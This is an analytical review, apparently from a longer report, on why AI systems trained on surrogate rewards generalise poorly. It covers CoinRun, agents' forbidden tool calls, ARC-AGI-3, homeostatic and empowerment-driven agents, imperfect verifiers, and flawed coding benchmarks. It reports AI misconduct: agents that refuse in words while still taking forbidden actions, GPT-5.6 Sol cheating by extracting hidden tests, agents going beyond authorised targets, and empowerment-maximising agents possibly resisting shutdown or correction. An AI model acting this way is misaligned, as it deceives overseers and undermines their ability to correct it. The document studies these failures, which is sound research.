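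p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where p_agent is the probability under the first mixture and p_device the probability under the second.

The reward was correct in this experiment, so the failure did not come from a surrogate. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same points on every training level, so more training on those levels could not have separated the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A later paper with the same short title, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment. Its agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth.

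A little variety in training wasn't always enough to prevent brittleness. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. It kept using location as a guide even when the researchers spread the cheese over a wider area, until the area became quite large. In another game, agents earned points only for opening chests, which used up keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

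A chatbot's training data can be ambiguous in the same way, for example when the answers raters prefer are nearly always both accurate and polite. More varied comparisons would help, as varied levels did in CoinRun, unless raters systematically preferred politeness to accuracy.

These experiments are old for the field, and the agents were small networks trained only on their games. A large language model starts a task with a great deal of prior knowledge, which may help it infer what its developers meant. But studies of recent chatbots still find behaviour that depends on context.

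### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Chatbots increasingly work as agents that write replies and also issue *tool calls*, which are commands to other software, such as to search a database or send money. Much of their safety training and testing concerns what they write. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in writing also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful requests in simulated workplaces, along with tools that the models were not supposed to use for those purposes.

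All six models sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden call anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. There were 219 such cases even when the standing instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. The share of runs without a forbidden call differed between the most and least favourable wordings of those instructions by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and 57 for the least steady.

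Cartagena and Teixeira used the model's last message, after all its tool calls, to judge whether it had refused, so their count includes any model that fetched private records and then declined to pass them on. The model shouldn't have opened the records, but this is a milder failure than carrying out a request while claiming to refuse it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a more direct comparison by writing matching versions of each harmful request, one for an ordinary chat and others for a model with tools. In the ordinary tool version, the five open models they tested made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently safer. A safety reminder in the instructions cut the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. The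 tool versions also named particular tools, so part of the difference between the chat and tool results may come from wording.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern and suggests that it occurs because safety training acts on the text a model writes, while the model chooses tools through a different process that the training doesn't directly govern. But in a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training models to refuse in text also made some of them withhold the tool call, although the same training method didn't work cleanly on every model.

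A rater who approves of a refusal in chat has made no mistake, so these failures seem to come from training that covered too few situations, as in CoinRun, rather than from rater error, as in flattery. None of these studies compared models trained on human approval with similar models trained only on examples of good refusals, so they can't show whether approval signals make the problem worse. A developer who trained only on written examples could easily end up with the same gap.

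### When nothing signals the change

The CoinRun agent could not correct its mistake because it had stopped learning by the time the researchers moved the coin, and it received no reward information after that. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels. Although it also received no reward information there, it pursued the coin instead of the end of the level.

Even without a score, an algorithm can detect that there are two possible goals from levels in which the coin is far from the end. To determine which goal the designers intended, it also needs a built-in assumption or an answer from a person. Similarly, chatbot developers who see a new kind of conversation in their logs can tell that the old feedback may not apply, but they need new evidence to know what a good answer would be.

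The product histories in earlier sections show how much a second signal can matter. Because Cursor also tracked how often its coding model edited code, it discovered that the model was avoiding risky edits. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the user trial, which measured much the same thing as the new reward. These are single cases, and other explanations are possible.

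Using a surrogate contributes more to this problem than to the others, because developers who could measure the real goal would notice when the system got worse at achieving it. But a correct measure helps only if developers keep applying it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the game CoinRun with a perfect reward, and the agent failed once the reward no longer guided its learning.

### Does training on approval generalise worse than imitation?

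If training on approval signals made models especially brittle, those models should do worse in new conditions than models trained to imitate good examples. Kirk and colleagues tested this with versions of LLaMA 7B. They trained some only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and gave others RLHF as well. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For general instructions, they tested the models on two new sets of requests, the harder of which asked for several steps in a row.

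The RLHF models did better than the fine-tuned ones on both familiar and unfamiliar material. But a model that starts with better performance can stay ahead even if its performance drops just as much, so Kirk and colleagues also compared the drops. The two kinds of model lost about the same amount on news articles, but the RLHF model lost much less on the multi-step instructions. The researchers call the results mixed after accounting for the RLHF models' initial advantage, but they found no sign that RLHF made the models generally more brittle.

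GPT-4, which had itself been trained on human feedback, judged the answers. It could share some of the preferences that RLHF instils, including one for longer answers, which the RLHF models tended to produce. The comparison therefore shows that the models' answers remained appealing on new material, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy.

RLHF clearly reduced the variety of outputs. When Kirk and colleagues asked for 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced variety further. Less variety could make a system less adaptable, because if its usual kind of answer fails, generating more answers is less likely to produce a good alternative.

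Later comparisons mostly use verifiable rewards instead of human approval. An influential study by Chu and colleagues tested a model on a card game and a navigation task. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), fine-tuned models tended to memorise the training cases, while models trained with reinforcement learning adapted better to changed rules and scenes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes this and reports that fine-tuning can do as well or better with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measured whether training damaged old abilities, which is a different question from whether new abilities carry over.

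Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, checked whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had received equal amounts of data. They trained a small open model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When the researchers matched this by fine-tuning the model on about 138,000 attempts, fine-tuning did about as well, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better.

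Hou and colleagues found that larger collections included more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and that these methods helped on unfamiliar tasks. But 90% of the examples in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Some of the measured differences may also reflect answer format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, several fine-tuned models scored about 1%, far below what guessing would achieve.

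Theoretical work also suggests that data coverage matters. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on how much RLHF's results can deteriorate beyond its n training examples. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. It holds for a simplified reward model and only if the training data covers the relevant features well enough, so it gives little assurance about how a chatbot will perform on tasks its training didn't cover.

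### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems cope with environments they haven't seen. Each environment is a small visual game with no instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers hold back. The test compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. For each completed level, the score is

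min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it. ARC Prize, which organises the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September using the Standard harness, software that connects every company's models to the games in the same way. The improvement is very large, but the formula punishes wasted actions so heavily that the early score doesn't mean models could complete only one level in 200.

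Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that harness, a run at the highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. News reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the setting matters. A model may therefore score low on an unfamiliar task either because it can't adapt or because it can't keep track of its own work.

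These results are evidence against the idea that systems trained on surrogates can't handle new environments, but they don't show which of the many training signals is responsible. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

### Competence and adherence

A system's *competence* is its ability to carry out a task, and its *adherence* is how closely it follows what people want while doing so. The evidence is now much stronger for brittle adherence than for brittle competence. The CoinRun agent crossed the level skilfully but did not pursue the coin, which was its intended goal. Chatbots that refused a request in words could still fill in the details of a forbidden tool call. ARC-AGI-3 measures only competence, because the only thing people want from the system there is to finish the level.

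Langosco and colleagues argue that this combination may be more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. A confused pharmacy agent would probably stop or produce an error that someone notices, but a competent one that had learned to keep customers satisfied could renew thousands of unsafe prescriptions without producing any error.

Adherence can improve too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and Astra in none. That is a large change, but it comes from the developer's own test of a known kind of failure, and it can't show how Astra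 would behave in situations OpenAI didn't think to test.

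## Would a system with needs of its own adapt better?

The pharmacy agent in the last section could go on renewing unsafe prescriptions because a patient's bleeding has no effect on the agent. An animal that keeps eating poisonous berries falls ill or dies. Some researchers think this difference helps explain why AI systems are brittle. An organism is under pressure to correct mistakes that threaten its survival, whereas an AI system's mistakes persist until a person notices them. These researchers propose building systems that can suffer damage, run out of resources and fail permanently. So far they have tested the idea only in very small simulations. Some of the simulated systems adapted well to change, but they helped others only when a designer had built in that behavior.

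### What organisms have that chatbots lack

Living things must keep taking in energy and repairing themselves, or they die. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that natural selection has therefore given them internal signals that rule out many fatal mistakes in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen calls these signals *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection. A language model has nothing comparable. If its processors overheat, it stops and does nothing to restart itself. Its weights also stay the same during a conversation, so a mistake leaves no trace except in the chat history.

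Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, criticizes RLHF for what he calls the "Frozen Synapse" problem. Developers train a model against a fixed record of people's preferences and then freeze its weights. If users later ask new kinds of questions, the model can't detect that it is failing or adjust.

This complaint is about when learning stops, not about human feedback. The CoinRun agent had the same problem even though its reward was correct. Cursor, meanwhile, keeps retraining its coding model on users' reactions. Tiwari is right, though, that the developer has to decide when to retrain a model and on what.

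The comparison with organisms also has a weakness, because survival pressure acts on mistakes that harm the organism itself. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a family about warfarin, the mistake harms the patient rather than the chatbot. Giving the chatbot needs of its own would help the patient only if her condition affected whether those needs were met.

### From self-maintenance to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that this connection can develop by itself. They start from two facts about living in the physical world. The first is *vulnerability*, which means that events can damage the parts an agent uses to sense, decide and act, making failure more likely. The second is *mortality*, which means that some failures are final. In most simulated training, by contrast, an agent that "dies" starts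 again.

Such an agent needs *homeostasis*, which means keeping itself within the limits that allow it to continue functioning. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the best way to do this over a long period is to maximise *empowerment*, the agent's control over its own future options. The usual formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much the choice of action determines what happens next. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For example, a robot that can reliably reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or three bits. If a broken wheel leaves only two rooms within reach, it has one bit. With a dead battery it has none.

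Christov-Moore and colleagues think maximising empowerment would make agents more robust. To keep its options open for years, an agent has to understand what causes what, and this knowledge should carry over to new situations better than habits learned for one task. The agent should also be wary of actions it can't undo, since these close off options.

Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument for care on the fact that other agents can also expand or limit an agent's options. When agents depend on each other, cooperation can leave all of them with more options than conflict would. The researchers add that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, because it controls even its own body imperfectly. It may therefore come to treat reliable partners as part of what it has to maintain.

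The step from vulnerability to care is the weakest part of the argument. It works only where an agent gains from another's well-being, and Christov-Moore and colleagues limit the claim to settings with enough interdependence. A frail 75-year-old, for example, does little to expand a chatbot's options. Heylighen starts from similar facts about life but concludes nearly the opposite. He argues that competition for resources made organisms selfish and led to fights over rank in social animals and to wars among humans. Care and conflict are both common in nature, so vulnerability alone doesn't determine which will develop.

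Christov-Moore and colleagues also say that current AI generalises poorly in open-ended settings. That is less true than it was, since GPT-6 Astra can work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without, as far as anyone knows, having needs of its own. The gap between competence and adherence is a stronger reason to consider their proposal, so their claim about care matters more than their claim about adaptability.

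### Networks that adjust their own learning

An early experiment tested only adaptability. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a small network that classified images of handwritten digits and whose functioning depended on the digits it saw. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower its learning rate (the size of the adjustment it makes after each example), while digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit and simulated the effect of "ingesting" it. It then tested itself on recent images with both the current and the changed learning rate, and accepted the change only if accuracy improved.

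The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that images of zeros, for example, counted as nines. When they swapped labels every 100 images, the highest rate they tested, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance accuracy, while the self-regulating network kept improving. When the labels never changed, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and found similar results with pictures of clothing.

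Vulnerability probably doesn't explain this success. Man and colleagues say that misreading a digit can lead the network to a harmful decision. In their published pseudocode, though, the network's reading only determines whether it tries a higher or a lower learning rate, and it then applies exactly the change it has tested. A misreading can make it test the less useful direction, but can't make it apply a change whose effect it hasn't tested. An ordinary program that tried out small changes to its learning rate might do as well. The researchers compared their network only with fixed and randomly drifting learning rates, not with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of its updates automatically.

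The network also needed correct labels after every swap to test itself, and it could adapt quickly because it kept receiving them. A chatbot doesn't get such labels when it gives people advice that nobody checks.

Tiwari's system has the same limitation. It calculates a "stress" signal from unexpectedly poor rewards and raises the learning rate as stress increases:

learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

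The tanh function levels off at one, so stress can make learning up to six times faster. Tiwari tested the system on balancing a simulated pole on a cart. When he roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass, the system recovered in about 45 attempts, while the standard system never did. But the standard system's learning rate had already fallen almost to zero, so it had little chance of adapting. Stress also depends on the reward, so it would stay low if users kept clicking thumbs-up on false reassurance.

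### Agents that feed a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with needs would help each other. In the simplest of their three simulated worlds, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner who had no other source. Each agent's energy was high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent was fed. The agent with the food learned to reduce a *drive*, a number that was small when its own energy was high and large when it was low. In some versions, the partner's drive also counted:

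total drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

where w was 0.5. The table shows what this does for one step in which the partner's energy is low and the agent's own energy is high. A lower number is better for the agent.

| Weight on the partner's need (w) | Expected drive after eating | Expected drive after passing the food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Without the extra term, passing the food only adds a risk of going hungry. With the term, passing is much better, and any weight above 0.1 would be enough to favor it in this situation.

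Over 20 runs per condition in each world, the trained agents didn't learn to help when their drive included only their own needs, even if they could observe the partner's energy. They did learn to help when their drive included the partner's need. Those that could also observe the partner's energy were more selective, passing food when the partner needed it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this experiment as support, and it does show that a shared drive can produce helping. But the helping came from a term for the partner's welfare that Yoshida and Man added to the objective, not from vulnerability. A developer might similarly add a reward for patients' welfare. In their third world, either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, yet agents without the added term still didn't help.

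But that isn't a fair test of the claim about long-term interests. An agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, while the training settings gave little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps ahead. An agent that planned further ahead might have found it worthwhile to look after its partner.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the effect in a hand-designed program simple enough to inspect at every step. In one task, helping left the helper with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a second task, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. It helped when moving and staying alive used little energy, but when they used a medium or high amount, it never helped at any tested weighting of the partner's need. Helping also stopped when Sanyal fed the agent a false reading of the partner's energy.

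### Survival without a reward

The agents that learned to share food and those that learned to balance a pole still learned from a reward. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tried to do without one. He simulated a bacterium-like body moving around a dish, steered by a controller with just 20 adjustable numbers in the tasks that needed sensing. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a score or an instruction to look for food. Shkolnikov ran the experiment three times, with 2,048 lineages in each condition.

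The surviving controllers learned to use the food signal and spent 68% to 86% of their time near food. A constant push in one direction could achieve at most 40.5%. Shkolnikov then reversed the signal, so that left meant right. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that kept varying recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs.

This is the clearest evidence that survival pressure can repair behaviour without anyone specifying the right behaviour. But it worked by replacing controllers that failed, and no single controller learned from its mistakes. A developer couldn't let thousands of pharmacy agents fail on real patients to find a few that worked. Shkolnikov also acknowledges that survival measures fitness for the population. He chose the rule that food prolongs life, so survival was a proxy for the behaviour he wanted.

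Like other surrogates, it had an unintended result. In an earlier version of the dish, a separate guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food. Selection led to a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to learn to steer, and he redesigned the dish so that a constant push would no longer be enough.

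### Needs are surrogates too

What would it mean to give a need to an AI system that has no metabolism? Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of such designs, treats it as an internal variable, such as battery level or mechanical strain, with a range that the system should stay within. A simple version is

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the range

where λ sets how much the need counts. Designers choose the variable, the range and the weight. Candia-Rivera hopes that this will stop success at a task from making up for damage to the system, but a large enough task reward would still outweigh the cost.

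Battery level is a sensible need to give a robot, but it is harder to say what a chatbot should need. If a company let a chatbot's "energy" rise whenever users came back, that energy would be another engagement signal. If it rose when patients recovered, it would track the right outcome, but the company would have to measure recovery, and developers use surrogates because they usually can't measure such outcomes.

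Sharing another's need has the same problem. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man's agents had to infer their partner's energy from an outward expression, a list of five numbers. They learned what the expressions meant from their own. This worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, but a chatbot is not built like its users. The frightened son will look relieved when he hears that warfarin is harmless, so a chatbot that shared his distress could learn to relieve it with the same false reassurance that his choice rewarded.

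Evolved drives are surrogates too. Heylighen points out that they sometimes mislead, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous. Natural selection removes drives that mislead organisms systematically, but this takes generations, and conditions can change faster. A taste for sugar that once guided people to ripe fruit now makes it easy to overeat. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, an early proposal for machines with needs of their own, Kelkar (2021) adds that a brain works with partial information and can push the body's organs until they fail.

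According to Heylighen, evolution has dealt with such failures by adding many partly independent signals and never combining them into a single score. This suggests that AI developers should track several separate signs of trouble, as Cursor did with its coding model, which they can do without giving a system a drive to survive.

A system can also satisfy an internal signal in ways that defeat the signal's purpose. Tiwari describes two known examples. Agents rewarded for novelty can become stuck watching random static, because it is always new. An agent that only minimises surprise could stay in a dark room where nothing happens. His own system explores more when its curiosity signal is low and less when the signal is high, so it doesn't always seek more novelty.

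A homeostatic system has the advantage of stopping when it reaches its preferred level, as in Lo and Zhao's theorem. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents to maximise empowerment, which has no such level, so their proposal gives up some of this protection.

### Would such a system accept correction?

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. Under their definitions, an agent that can no longer act has no empowerment, so being switched off is as bad for it as being destroyed. An agent that maximised its future options would have a reason to avoid both, even if people wanted to switch it off because it was harming someone.

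They reply that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world may be even more dangerous if it has no stake in it. They also suggest that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. Man and colleagues raised the same worry in 2022 and gave a related answer, that machines should be given more feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others.

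The first reply compares two dangers but doesn't remove either. The second depends on the agent caring about people, and in their experiments Yoshida and Man had to add that caring to the drive deliberately. Even an agent that cared might resist correction if it judged, rightly or wrongly, that the people it looked after would be worse off without it. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would accept being switched off.

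Heylighen finds it reassuring that today's AI lacks a survival drive. A system selected for usefulness has no inherited urge to compete with people or dominate them, and he expects it to err towards flattery instead. He still thinks it could harm people while pursuing goals that its users gave it. But adding a survival drive would introduce a motive that, on his account, current systems lack.

Shkolnikov proposes a compromise in which the drive can adapt but can't control its own permissions. Separate software would decide which actions the agent may take and record who authorised them, and the agent could not grant itself new powers or erase the record. He hasn't built this system, and he warns that an adaptive drive could abandon a safety rule if breaking it helped the system persist. People would still have to decide which rules to fix in advance and notice when they had left one out.

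## Do automatic tests, AI judges and assisted raters avoid the problem?

Developers can depend less on raters' unaided judgement by having a program check the answers, an AI model judge them, or an AI model help people judge them. Each option removes some human errors. But people still write the tests and the principles that AI judges apply, and different AI judges make many of the same mistakes.

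### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. At present, an expert usually grades an agent's advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". If the agent finds a better strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate, the strategy gets a low score and training makes the agent less likely to use it. The agent's performance is therefore limited by what raters can recognise.

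They would replace these grades with *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

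The chess models outplayed the weak players they had learned from, so Silver and Sutton's description of the ceiling as "impenetrable" is too strong as a claim about individual raters. But the models improved only by removing scattered mistakes. The ceiling is therefore most likely to hold where raters miss the same things.

One objection is that someone still has to choose which consequences count. An agent would recommend warfarin to nearly everyone if it were rewarded only for preventing strokes, but to nobody if it were rewarded only for preventing bleeding. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes sales, visits and likes, which are much the same signals social media feeds already use.

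Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the reward. A neural network would combine signals to suit the user's goal and adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They think this would let people correct a bad reward before it did much harm, though they admit that it can't guarantee success. With this design, the reward would again depend partly on users' approval. Someone who has taken a painkiller is a good judge of whether the headache has gone, so feedback after the event can be better than prejudgement. But the son who asked about warfarin can report tonight only that he feels relieved, because he can't know whether the drug has prevented a stroke.

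A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that agents of this kind could become very powerful, but argues that researchers don't yet know, even in outline, how to make them follow instructions or care about people.

### How a verifiable reward works

Mathematics and programming come closest to what Silver and Sutton want. In a typical set-up, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares the attempts with each other:

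advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight pass or all fail, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program is unaffected by tone, length and confidence, so it avoids the errors they cause in human raters. It also doesn't get tired, and it can accept a proof that no available rater would have understood.

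But an automatic check can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Rad and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a quantity J, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added such errors at random while training a model on programming tasks.

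| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Best average score on unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

Even when the check was wrong 30% of the time, the score fell by only about two points. In the last row the check is no better than a coin toss, so most of that score probably reflects what the model could do before training. Small differences between rows may be due to chance, because all the runs used the same random seed.

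Developers can also correct for such errors if they can estimate how common the errors are. Cai and colleagues tested two corrections, and both improved the trained models' reasoning, whether the errors in the checks were real or artificial. But random errors are easier to deal with than those from a badly written test, which makes the same mistake every time it runs.

### Mistakes in the tests

Two audits by OpenAI show how common badly written tests can be. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and must repair the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

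OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem's tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things that the description had left out.

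The 138 problems were unusually hard for the model, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The selection also made it hard to find tests that accept bad repairs, because a model will tend to pass such tests, and those problems are then unlikely to be among the 138.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and engineers who reviewed the tasks separately put it at 34.1%. This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers found them in 9.4% of tasks, and the AI agents and researcher found them in 4.1%.

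The leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete repairs that the tests missed. Others may come from memory, since the problems and their solutions are public. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. Its reasoning for one of them included a setting that the software's developers had introduced in a later version.

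These sets measure finished models, and companies don't publish how many of their training problems have similar flaws. But OpenAI attributes the flaws to the fact that programmers write tests to check one particular change to a project, not to define every acceptable solution. Training problems collected from the same kind of project would probably have the same flaws.

The two flaws would affect training differently. If a test is too strict, every attempt will usually fail and the model will learn nothing from the problem. But if one attempt happens to use the expected name, training will favour it over others that work equally well. A test that accepts incomplete repairs does more harm, because it rewards them as much as complete repairs, which are often harder to find.

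### When a model cheats

A model may also look for ways to pass a check without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

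The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other evidence that included test results supplied by OpenAI.

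METR could inspect the attempts and decide how to count them. An automatic check in training rewards a successful cheat like any other pass unless developers add a similar review. METR did not show that Sol had learned to cheat from such rewards, and it notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Exploiting the reward may also lead to broader misbehaviour, as it did in training experiments cited in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

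METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

### Judges that follow written principles

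Automatic tests can't check whether a reply to a frightened son is tactful and honest, so developers also use AI models as judges. The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It starts with a list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the answer from each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they use human choices in RLHF. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

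A written standard could remove some of the inconsistency between raters. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined HH-RLHF comparisons on which annotators often disagreed. They attributed 37% of the disagreement to annotators setting different thresholds and 29% to annotators valuing different qualities. A single judge with one set of principles would have neither problem. Yeh and colleagues also cite a study in which feedback from weak language models was at least as good as human annotation.

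But whoever writes the principles now influences every comparison, and a bad principle does harm each time the judge applies it. The judge also learned what words like "honest" mean from human writing and, in many cases, from earlier human feedback. In some HH-RLHF pairs, both answers were harmful or false, and raters had no way to reject both. An AI judge that has to choose between them must also favor a bad answer.

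AI judges have several of the weaknesses that earlier audits found in people and reward models. Research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that they tend to favour longer answers, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that both kinds of judge can overlook misinformation. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a measure of bias towards a particular style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and length bias differed between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

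The resemblance doesn't prove that AI judges learned these biases from people, although they could have done so in training. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, found that they also tended to give their own answers higher scores, a bias that a human rater wouldn't bring to the task. Gong and colleagues warn that if a developer updates a judge using answers it previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

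### Whether AI judges make the same mistakes

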